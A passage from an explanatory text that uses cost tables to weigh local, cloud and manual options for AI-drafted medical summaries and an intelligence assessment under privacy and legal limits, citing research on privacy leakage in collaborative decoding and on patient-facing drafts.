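| Isolated, no review | $5 | $220 | $0 | $225 |
| Isolated, review catches a third | $5 | $147 | $11 | $163 |
| Isolated, stronger model with 5% errors, same review | $5 | $67 | $11 | $83 |
| Doctor working by hand | $0 | $40 | $50 | $90 |

The first two steps fail. Splitting doesn't help much either, because a summary depends on the whole record. In one test from *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026), a small local model that could see the private medical context scored 50.1, while a large cloud model without it scored 38.7. Combining them raised the score to 66.4 but leaked private information to the cloud. The clinic would therefore go to the fourth step and look for a better local model.

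However, the best three options are within $7 of each other, so the choice depends on how many errors the clinic's own doctors catch. If they caught 88 percent, the existing isolated model would cost about $43 per letter and the cloud $66. Before spending anything on a new model, the clinic could plant errors in 50 summaries and count how many the doctors fix. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, experts rated most of an open-weight model's drafts for cancer patients as needing low to moderate editing, which gives some reason for optimism about local models. The paper also warns that reviewers may trust such drafts too much.

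The law rules out the commercial cloud for the intelligence assessment. Suppose a wrong judgement about the radar site costs $2 million on average. The current isolated model is wrong in 5 percent of cases, a stronger model would be wrong in 2 percent, and the analyst working alone is wrong in 3 percent. A second analyst catches 80 percent of errors. The table leaves out the leak term because it is only about $50.

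| Option | Expected cost of errors |
|---|---|
| Present model, no review | $100,000 |
| Present model, second analyst | $20,000 |
| Stronger model inside, second analyst | $8,000 |
| Written by hand, second analyst | $12,000 |

The office could split off background reading on public sources, but the search terms might reveal which site interests it. Its best option is to bring in the stronger model and have a second analyst check the work. Until that model arrives, the analyst should write the assessment herself, unless doing so would delay an urgent warning by a day and the delay would cost more than $8,000. In that case, she should use the present model and have her colleague check the result.
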